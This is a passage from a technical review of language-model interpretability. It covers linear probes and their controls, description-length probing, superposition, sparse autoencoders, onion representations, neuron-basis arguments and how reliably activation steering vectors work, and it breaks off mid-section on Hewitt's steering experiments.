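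A control can, however, target a specific cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will let the model recover the right answer when it answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can still learn that early positions succeed more often, but nothing else. The real probes outperform it in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. Position can't explain that difference, although some other cue might.

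### How many bits the labels take

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how difficult it is to predict the labels from the activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this difficulty as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the activations have a clear structure with respect to the labels, the message can be short.

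One way to do it is the online code. Alice sends a small first block of labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01 bits, while a coin toss always costs 1 bit. A concept that a probe can pick up from few examples therefore has a short code. Alternatively, Alice can send the probe itself followed by the labels, in which case a complicated probe makes the message longer. Voita and Titov found that the two methods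 agreed closely.

They repeated the part-of-speech experiment with ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers. At the embedding layer, which has no information about context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). But the online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones and about 5,100 without any compression. At the next layer, it was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs at the embedding layer, accuracy gave the wrong ranking, with the random tags ahead, in eight, while code length gave the correct ranking in all ten.

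These probes were nonlinear, so the results provide little evidence about linearity. The online code works equally well with a linear probe, and it then measures how easily a linear function can learn the concept. It still doesn't show whether the probe is reading the concept or a cue, because a simple cue also has a short code.

### Untrained networks

Probing a network with random weights can show how much of a probe's success comes from the network's training. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word embeddings and randomized all the weights above them. The part-of-speech probe scored 91.3% on the embeddings alone, 95.7% on the random network's first layer and 97.8% on the trained network's first layer. Randomly mixing in the surrounding words therefore accounted for about two thirds of the trained network's gain over the embeddings. Code length separated the networks more clearly, at 294 kilobits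 for the random one and 192 for the trained one.

Baselines like this also need care. Li and colleagues' linear probes for black, white and empty classified 71% to 73% of squares correctly on an untrained Othello-GPT and 77% to 80% on the trained one. Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37% for an untrained network, which is hard to believe because always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time. Li and colleagues' baseline is more plausible, and the 99.6% result for "mine" and "yours" is a large improvement even over that.

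### Generalisation across conditions

Bernardi and colleagues developed a stricter test in neuroscience, which holds out whole combinations of conditions rather than random examples. For instance, one could train a probe for French on "king" and "roi" and test it on "queen" and "reine". They call the average score over all such splits cross-condition generalisation performance.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. Linear decoders could read all 35 from the last hidden layer with an accuracy close to 1, including arbitrary groupings the network had not been trained to report. When the researchers held out some of the digits from the decoders' training, only the two groupings that the network had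 learned to report generalised significantly better than a random arrangement would. If a concept must generalise in this way, ordinary decoding accuracy would have wrongly counted the other 33 groupings as concepts.

They found the same gap in monkeys that had learned to respond to four images in two unannounced contexts. Shortly after an image appeared, a decoder identified the context from neurons in one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 0.9 accuracy, but its cross-condition score was at chance. Before the image appeared, cross-condition scores for context were significantly lower on trials where the monkeys later made a mistake, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not drop significantly. This might suggest that the stricter test is closer to what the animal uses, but the average drops in the two measures were similar in two of the three brain areas, and the estimates for ordinary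 decoding were much noisier.

Parallel offsets usually help a probe to generalise, but they don't guarantee it. On the original sheet of graph paper, a probe that puts its boundary midway between "king" and "roi", at 2.5 on the horizontal axis, also classifies "queen" and "reine" correctly. On the slanted sheet, "king" is at (2, 1) and "roi" is at (5, 1), so the boundary is at 3.5. "Queen", at (4, 3), falls on the French side, so the probe gets only "reine" right. The offsets from English to French are parallel on both sheets. The probe fails on the slanted sheet because the sex of the monarch also affects the horizontal coordinate, and a probe fitted only to two male words can't correct for that.

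*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies the test to language models. It sorts inputs into eight conditions, four on each side of a division, then trains on three conditions from each side and tests on the remaining two. The score is the average over all 16 ways of choosing the two test conditions. This kind of test only measures generalisation to the conditions it includes, so a probe for truth that generalises from cities to animals may still fail on negated sentences.

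### What would support more than separability

To show that a concept is decodable, researchers must test the probe on combinations of conditions absent from training and compare it with the best classifier that uses only surface cues. A claim that the model learned the representation also requires a comparison with an untrained network of the same architecture. For a concept with degrees, such as sentiment, researchers should report the error in the predicted value, not just how often the probe finds the right side of a boundary. Showing that the model uses the concept requires an intervention.

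*Excess Separability* notes that a failed probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. A closely related property may still be decodable there, as in the Othello result.

Despite these problems, there is a good reason to care whether a probe is linear. Hewitt and Liang observe that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. We therefore learn little from finding that information is present, and need to know what form it takes. As Elhage and colleagues argued, a neuron can pick out a linear feature in a single step. If a probe can read "mine" with the vector w, a neuron in the next layer can do the same with w as its input weights. To read "black", it would need earlier neurons to combine ownership with the turn. A layer can make only a limited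 number of features readable in this way at once, but for any one feature, a good linear probe shows that the next layer could use it immediately.

The next layer may not have the right weights, however, or there may be no next layer. The lack of a next layer could be why the one-layer Othello network doesn't use its board representation. Its only layer is followed by just a linear map from the activation to a score for each move, and whether a move is legal depends on a whole line of squares in a way that no weighted sum can capture.

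## Activations as weighted sums of feature vectors

A linear probe reads one concept and leaves the rest of the activation unexplained. The additive sense is a claim about the whole activation. In the definition that Elhage and colleagues gave in *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature i has a representation vector Wᵢ. When features are present with intensities x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Researchers usually also allow a constant vector b, the same for every input, which gives

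h = b + Σ xᵢWᵢ.

On the original graph paper, b can be the position of "king", (1, 1). The vector for French is then (3, 0), and the vector for female is (0, 2). "Reine" has both features, so its position is (1, 1) + (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (4, 3).

Saying that an activation is a weighted sum of vectors is a very weak claim by itself. If the weights can be anything, any two nonparallel vectors in a plane can be combined to give every point in it. The claim becomes interesting only when each weight has to equal the intensity of a feature, and the features and their vectors are the same for every text. Most researchers add that only a few weights are nonzero at once.

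### More features than dimensions

A d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually orthogonal vectors, but a language model seems to represent far more than d features. In superposition, a model stores more features than the activation has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *almost* orthogonal vectors grows exponentially with d, although the number of features a network can both store and read back is smaller.

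Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Take three features in two dimensions, each with intensity 1 when present, whose vectors have length 1 and are at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first feature is present, the inner products of the activation with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero turn these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct intensities. If the first two features are present, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features look half as strong as they are. If all three are present, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were.

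So superposition works best for sparse features, which are rarely present together. Elhage and colleagues showed this with small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version that didn't replace negative outputs with zero never stored more features than it had dimensions. The researchers had made the features themselves, so they knew what to look for, and they thought it was very unclear how much of this would generalise to real networks.

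### Two claims in one definition

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, returned to the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024. One of the two claims it had run together is that features are one-dimensional, meaning that a single direction and a single number describe each of them. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah now reserves "linear representation" for this claim, which has two parts:

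- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the network adds their vectors. The representation of feedback in an informal style is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal writing.
- Intensity as scaling: the length of the vector that a feature contributes represents how intense the feature is, or perhaps how confident the model is that it is present. If a text is probably about Monday but might not be, the Monday vector is shorter.

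A feature can behave linearly without being one-dimensional. If a model places the days of the week around a circle, for example, each day has its own direction, and its representation lies closer to the centre when the day is less certain. Both conditions can then hold even though no single direction represents "day of the week".

Olah thinks that most interpretability methods could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of mathematical linearity would send researchers "back to the drawing board". The example given is the question of how to think about a network's weights. We can see the problem by taking a neuron in the next layer with input weights u. If the activation is a sum, then

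u·h = u·b + Σ xᵢ(u·Wᵢ).

The number u·Wᵢ is the effect of one unit of feature i on the neuron's input, regardless of which other features are present. Researchers can calculate it from the weights without running the model. If two features together produced something other than the sum of their vectors, or if doubling a vector changed its meaning, this effect would not be fixed, and researchers could not interpret the weights one feature at a time.

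Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function can recover each feature's intensity up to some noise, but was unsure whether it belonged in the definition. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) argues against relying even on the first two conditions, because one direction can steer a language model towards four different tasks, each at a different strength.

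### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

Researchers rarely know a model's features in advance, so they try to learn them from a large collection of activations. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. It first computes m weights from the activation, where m is much larger than d, and sets nearly all of them to zero. It then uses the remaining weights to rebuild the activation:

f = σ(E(h − b) + c), and ĥ = b + Σ fᵢDᵢ.

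E is a matrix, b and c are constant vectors, and D₁ to Dₘ are the dictionary vectors. Training adjusts all of these to make ĥ close to h. The function σ enforces sparsity, for instance by keeping only the 50 largest weights. Other designs penalize each nonzero weight.

The output ĥ has the additive form whatever the activations are like, so the form is not evidence for the hypothesis. The evidence depends on how small the error is, how few terms are needed, and whether the terms correspond to anything recognisable. By these standards, the method has had success. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Less than a year later, Anthropic had a dictionary of 13 million features, some of them for particular neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Olah noted that Claude, Anthropic's language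 model, also has information about small coffee shops and street corners there, and estimated that the full number of features was at least a hundred times greater.

Recognisable terms can also come from clusters of similar inputs. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one vector for every data point rebuilds each activation perfectly with a single term. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of January 2024 describes something close to this in small networks trained to classify handwritten digits. Many of the terms were interpretable and stood for a particular way of drawing a digit. But to get a low error, the researchers needed either about as many dictionary vectors as images or many active terms per image. They also found no number of features at which the error stopped falling sharply, which they had hoped to see because it would have suggested that they had found the true features.

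### The unexplained error

Larger dictionaries leave less error, but the error seems to level off above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the remaining error vector, h − ĥ, for sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations.

They first tried to predict the error vector from the activation with a linear map. Depending on the autoencoder, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. This linearly predictable part does little to undermine the additive sense, because it could consist of features that the dictionary has not learned yet, or of components that are active on almost every token and so don't suit a method that looks for sparse ones.

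The remaining, nonlinear part is more of a problem because, in the middle layers of the Gemma models, its size stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active terms stayed the same. Engels and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its terms were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. They conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer undiscovered linear features, though these differences are small.

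Nonlinear error can arise even without nonlinear features, because the step that chooses the weights is itself nonlinear and can drop a weak feature that is in the sum. Engels and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the dictionary and replacing that step with a slower search for better weights. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Poorly chosen weights are therefore not the main cause of the nonlinear error, although the dictionary could still contain the wrong vectors.

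One of their results favours the additive sense. A linear function of the activation predicts the activation's squared length almost perfectly. Leaving out b, we should expect this if features are either on or off and their vectors are orthogonal, because then xᵢ² = xᵢ and the squared length is Σ xᵢ‖Wᵢ‖². But activations that vary by only a small amount δ around a large constant vector b would also give this result, since ‖b + δ‖² is approximately ‖b‖² + 2b·δ.

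Replacing the activation with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss, and both parts of the error contributed to the rise roughly in proportion to their size. The overall damage depends on how it is measured. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a language model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but replied that such conversions are difficult because the right scaling curve is hard to find.

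### Why a good reconstruction doesn't identify the features

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the network computes with the terms in the dictionary. On the graph paper, with "king" as b, the vectors (3, 0) for French and (0, 2) for female rebuild all four words exactly. A dictionary with one vector for each of the other words also does this: (3, 0) for "roi", (0, 2) for "queen" and (3, 2) for "reine". This word-by-word dictionary uses at most one term per word, while the first uses two for "reine". Training for sparsity would therefore favour the word-by-word dictionary, even though none of its terms is active for both French words.

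The network might use either set of vectors. If later neurons respond to French words in general, the network uses the French vector. If a neuron responds only to "reine", it makes more sense to treat (3, 2) as a feature. A network could contain both kinds of neuron. All of these directions would then be features, but adding up their vectors would count the same information twice.

Inserting the reconstruction into the model can't settle this, because both dictionaries produce the same ĥ. Reconstruction error also depends on how much each component varies, not on whether later layers use it, so a dictionary can miss a small component that determines the model's answer and still score well. To find out which terms matter, researchers have to change them one at a time and observe the effect.

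### Codes that use magnitude

A network could also store information in a way that breaks the link between length and intensity. Elhage and colleagues give an example in an appendix. To store two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 in a single number t, one can round x down to a multiple of 1/Z and use the space between multiples for y:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z.

With Z = 10, x = 0.7 and y = 0.4 give t = 0.74. They doubted that networks would use such codes much, because gradient descent would probably struggle to learn them and the network would have to decompress the numbers before doing most things with them. They estimated that compressing and decompressing this way would take at least 36 neurons to beat a linear scheme.

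A simpler magnitude code did appear in a language model under artificial conditions. In the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Olah describe a one-layer model trained to keep very few neurons active. They also removed the path by which information normally bypasses the MLP layer, which made the model much worse. One of its neurons fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", and no other neuron distinguished the two cases. The model predicted words such as "was" and "had" when this neuron fired weakly, and "acy" when it fired strongly.

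The softmax formula makes this possible. Suppose three features A, B and C never occur together, a neuron's value x is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the output layer computes the scores x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8.

| Neuron's value | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The right feature always has the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the model assign it a probability close to 1. But increasing x changes which feature is represented rather than making the same feature more intense, so scaling does not correspond to intensity.

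### Onion representations

The most developed counterexample comes from Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks, which keep a single running vector, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens from a set of 30 symbols. The network must hold the entire sequence in that vector before it starts repeating.

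In the larger networks, each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues showed this by learning a rotation of the vector, swapping the part for one position with the same part from another sequence, and checking whether the network then produced the correct mixture of the two sequences. These swaps failed completely in the smallest networks, where a variant that looked for subspaces holding pairs of neighbouring tokens also failed.

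The small networks seem to use the same directions for every position and a different magnitude for each. In a simplified version, with a vector E for each symbol, the sequence "c, a, b" becomes

h = E(c) + 0.1E(a) + 0.01E(b).

The largest component determines the first output, "c". The network then receives "c" as its next input and removes E(c), which leaves "a" as the largest component, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network must peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones. To test it, they replaced token A at position j with token B by adding the difference between their vectors, E(B) − E(A), scaled by a learned factor for that position. The table shows how often each kind of intervention worked.

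| Dimensions | Repeats correctly | Swap one position's subspace | Swap pair subspaces | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

When the researchers removed the exponential change of scale from one position to the next, the onion edit's accuracy fell to 21%. But the edit also works in the large networks, which have separate subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence that the small networks use one depends just as much on other methods failing. With 64 dimensions, neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe could read the whole sequence at once, but probes that removed one token after another could read it.

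It's less clear how far the onion representation counts against the additive sense. The simplified equation is a sum. If we treat "a in second place" as a feature with the vector 0.1E(a), then composition as addition holds, and the onion edit just adds a vector. But intensity as scaling fails, because making that vector ten times longer gives "a in first place" rather than a stronger "a in second place". Linear decoding fails as well, because features for different positions share a direction. Elhage and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply when they remarked that even nonlinear codes can be seen as linear ones with more exotic features. The equation still holds under this reading, but its features lack the properties that made the equation useful.

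There is also good reason to doubt that language models rely on onions. The networks studied were small and recurrent, and their only task was to copy sequences of tokens. An onion suits that task unusually well because the network needs the tokens in a fixed order and receives each one back as input after producing it. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that an onion can't serve as a general memory that lets a network retrieve items in any order, and that they found onions only in small networks. They argue that large language models may face similar pressure to compress, since they also have to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small space, but the study didn't test any transformers. The onion therefore refutes the claim that neural networks always represent features linearly, but it is weak evidence about language models.

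### Neurons as the terms

In late 2026, several researchers also questioned superposition, an idea that had become popular partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence. The original example was a circuit in an image network that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron uses that combination. In Cammarata's view, many neurons that look polysemantic started with one meaning and then acquired related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

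Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neurons' "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on the chosen thresholds, including what counts as one thing.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. That task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, but the descriptions also predicted activations token by token well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing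 a neuron. Tigges and colleagues also write that some neurons really are polysemantic.

A neuron's output may be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to produce "John". They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They interpreted the outputs with the J-lens, which Anthropic describes as a linear map based on averages over many token positions, so their result depends partly on the assumption that a direction keeps roughly the same meaning across contexts.

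*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, the directions of greatest variance gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than individual neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters points out that one reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate its behaviour in untested situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

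If the argument for neurons is right, activations are still weighted sums, but the vectors being summed are neurons' output vectors rather than learned features. Shone and Dunlap note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. An MLP layer's output is therefore exactly Σ aᵢwᵢ, apart from any constant, where aᵢ is neuron i's activation and wᵢ is its output vector. This sum has no reconstruction error, and the network certainly computes its terms. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, which removes one reason to prefer a learned dictionary.

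But this equation is true of every such layer, including one with random weights, so it isn't evidence for the hypothesis. The claim that needs testing is that aᵢ is the intensity of one concept, and findings about neurons only loosely fit the idea that a more intense concept just scales up its vector. Cammarata describes a neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for sea voyages in general, so a smaller activation can mean a broader topic instead of less of the same one. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately also allows a single direction to have two meanings.

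Superposition would remain in the residual stream even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, every layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be orthogonal, and the contributions of different neurons would still interfere. Conversely, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, simply because orthogonal features don't line up with them.

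## Changing behaviour by adding vectors or swapping subspaces

Only an experiment on the running model can settle whether later layers respond to a neuron's output vector, a probe vector or a dictionary vector. Researchers change an activation, let the model continue, and compare the result with the original output. Under the intervention sense, adding a fixed vector should change the target concept and nothing else.

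### What counts as steering one concept

To state this exactly, we need a score for how strongly the output expresses a concept. After "Long live the", we can use log P("roi") − log P("king") for French versus English, and log P("queen") − log P("king") for female versus male. Let m(h) be the score for the target concept when the model continues from activation h, and let m′(h) be the score for some other concept. On a given set of texts and range of strengths c, the vector v steers for the target if

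- m(h + c·v) rises steadily with c, ideally along a straight line with the same slope for every text, and
- m′(h + c·v) = m′(h) for every other concept that can vary independently of the target.

Lee and colleagues summarise the intervention sense as the claim that a concept "can be modified by adding a steering vector". This claim is weaker because it omits both conditions, and many successful demonstrations support only this weaker version.

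Part of the definition holds automatically at the last layer. By the softmax formula, adding c·v to the context embedding λ(x) changes log P(y) − log P(y′) by c·v·(γ(y) − γ(y′)), which is proportional to c for any v. At earlier layers, the changed activation passes through many more nonlinear layers, so the effect is not guaranteed to be proportional to c.

The strength can't grow without limit either, because most transformers rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer uses it. Suppose h has length 10 and v has length 1 and is at right angles to it. Adding 10v turns the activation by 45 degrees, and adding 100v turns it by 84. In the second case, after rescaling to length 10, the original h contributes only about a tenth of what it did before. Very strong steering therefore leaves little of the information about the text, which may be why it often reduced the output to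 repetition in Srivastav's language experiments. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* supports this focus on angles. For four concepts, linear probes did just as well when every activation had the same length, and stayed close to chance when given only the lengths.

### Finding a steering vector

The most common method takes a difference of means. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, followed a version called contrastive activation addition:

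1. Write questions with two possible answers, (A) and (B), one of which shows the target trait. Randomise which letter that is, so that the vector doesn't simply stand for the letter.
2. Run the model on each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the trait and once by the other letter. Record the activation at the letter, at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over all the questions to get v.
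4. On a new question, add c·v to the activation at the last token, and let the model answer.

If "king" and "roi" are one pair and "queen" and "reine" the other, this procedure gives (3, 0) on the graph paper. The procedure has several variants. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also tests the direction along which the differences vary most and the direction given by a probe's weights. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) computes its difference of means from just 50 texts that show a concept and 50 that don't.

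The alternative is to learn the vector by gradient descent. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the d entries of v. Each training step adds v to the activation, computes the probability the model assigns to the desired response, and adjusts v to raise that probability. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes a more elaborate objective, which trains one vector both to promote a concept and to suppress it. The method suppresses the concept by removing the activation's component along v. Learning a vector can take as little as one example, according to work cited in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025).

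These methods use different evidence to choose a vector. A difference of means depends only on activations that the model produced, and researchers test its effect on the output afterwards, whereas gradient descent selects the vector for that effect.

### Swapping part of an activation

Instead of adding a vector, researchers can replace part of one activation with the corresponding part of another. In distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers also learn which part to replace.

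Suppose we think a model stores the country in a question separately from what the question asks about it. The base input is "The capital of Germany is", and the source input is "The official language of France is". If we could transfer only the country, the model should answer "Paris". Transferring everything should give "French", and transferring nothing should give "Berlin". The search records both activations and computes

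h′ = h(base) + P(h(source) − h(base)),

where P projects onto a subspace with a chosen number of dimensions. Inside this subspace, h′ matches the source, and at right angles to it, h′ matches the base. The model then continues from h′. Gradient descent rotates the subspace to make "Paris" more probable, and does the same for many other pairs of inputs, while the model's weights stay fixed. The final score is how often swaps give the expected answer on new pairs.

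Csordás and colleagues used learned swaps of this kind on their recurrent networks. Guerner and colleagues made their hybrids similarly, but took the subspace from LEACE instead of training one. A swap does not require choosing a strength c, and the values it puts into the subspace are always ones the model produced for some real input.

Projecting at right angles is limiting because it uses the same direction for both reading and writing. On the slanted sheet, transferring only the language of "reine", at (7, 3), should move "king" from (2, 1) to "roi", at (5, 1). Swapping the horizontal coordinate moves it to (7, 1) instead. No other single direction works either, because we read the language along (1, −1) but change it by moving along (1, 0). A search can therefore fail because the subspace was too restricted, even though a linear edit exists.

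A search can also mislead when it succeeds. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is −1 for Germany and 1 for France but has no effect on later layers. The second coordinate does affect later layers, but it is 0 for every ordinary input. Swapping either coordinate alone leaves the output unchanged. Swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1) turns the base activation (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which changes the answer. The swap uses the difference in the first coordinate to change the second, which never happens on ordinary inputs. A search by gradient descent scores this direction as highly as one the model actually uses.

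Swapping the whole activation avoids the problem and shows how much a partial swap could achieve. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for factual recall in 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They replaced, for example, a model's activation at "Germany" with its own activation at "France", and the answer changed as intended in a median of 55% of cases. Since even a full swap within the same model often fails, a subspace swap that works half the time may be a very good result.

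They also swapped in activations from a different model after rotating them and multiplying them by a single number. They calculated the rotation directly from data, without gradient descent, and the median success rate was 41%. A version that used only 256 dimensions per model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. This is good evidence that much of the information needed for recall lies in a modest linear subspace, though it doesn't show that each fact or country has its own direction there.

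### How reliably steering works

Steering for an output language can be very effective, as in Srivastav's experiments, but results for personality traits and opinions are much less consistent.

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They scored each model's preference as its logit for the answer that shows the trait minus its logit for the other answer. A logit is the number a model gives a token before softmax turns it into a probability. They added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the scores. Steerability is the slope of this line, so it measures how much steering changes the model's preference, regardless of its initial preference. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses this measure.

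A vector can appear to work because its average slope is positive, even if the slope is negative for many questions. For example, if half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half have a slope of −1, the average is 1. Tan and colleagues found that slopes varied widely across the questions in every dataset, and some were negative. For several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

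Part of the variation came from irrelevant details of the format. Steering worked better on a corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) dataset when the target answer was labelled B, and on a self-awareness dataset when it was labelled A. Whether the target answer was "Yes" or "No" also mattered. These biases appeared even though the training questions were balanced. They explained much of the variation for some datasets but left most of it unexplained for others.

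The vectors often still worked when the researchers changed the system prompt or the user's instructions, but less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They transferred better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show. Steerability also depended more on the dataset than on the model, which suggests that some of these traits are harder to steer in general.

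*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) helps explain why. It compares seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. None was clearly the best, and they often produced vectors that pointed in different directions. Steering worked better when the individual differences averaged to make the vector had high cosine similarity with one another, and when the two groups of activations were better separated. The cosine result connects the intervention sense to the subspace sense, because the average offset fits all the pairs if their offsets are roughly the same but may fit very few otherwise.

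The usual tests may also make steering look better than it is. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* describes a standardised evaluation by Pres and colleagues, in which contrastive activation addition was less effective than earlier studies had reported for a variety of behaviours. *SteeringControl* (2025) points out that studies are hard to compare because they use different data, methods and definitions, even for a single behaviour such as refusing a request.

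Multiple-choice answers can also be a poor guide to what a model will do. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added the same vectors at the same strengths while models filled in questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. They compared nine ways of finding vectors in four open-weight models, and found that largely separate directions controlled the models' answers about themselves and their choices in the tasks. A vector that raises a model's questionnaire score therefore may not make it take more risks.

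It is unclear whether steering gets harder as models grow. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports an attempt to steer models towards wrong answers to factual questions. This worked on the smaller models, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The test used only a handful of questions and one method, and making a model state a falsehood may be harder than changing its tone or language.

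### Steering for several concepts at once

If each vector satisfied the intervention sense, we could steer for two concepts simply by adding both vectors. Hewitt notes that Hong and colleagues (2026) and van der Weij and colleagues (2024) had difficulty getting this to work robustly, although both found ways to improve it.

The milder problem is that each vector may affect both concepts, even though the effect of adding both vectors is still the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one unit of v₁ raises the score for French by 3 and the score for formality by 1, while one unit of v₂ raises French by 1 and formality by 2. Adding 1.2v₁ − 0.6v₂ then raises French by 3 and leaves formality unchanged. The more serious problem is that the effects may not sum, in which case we can't calculate the right combination this way.

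Superposition makes some side effects unavoidable. Suppose three feature vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. A steering vector in that plane that changes the inner product with only the first would have to be perpendicular to the other two, and only the zero vector is. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can hide the interference with the other two features only while those features are absent. So a model that stores more features than it has dimensions can satisfy the second condition only approximately, or only on texts where few features are present.

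### One direction for four tasks

Hewitt's experiments of November 2026 show the more serious failure, in which effects neither scale nor add. Hewitt steered common language models toward common goals, such as making responses negative in sentiment, as judged by another language model. Hewitt learned the vectors by gradient descent on an objective that rewards the desired responses and includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

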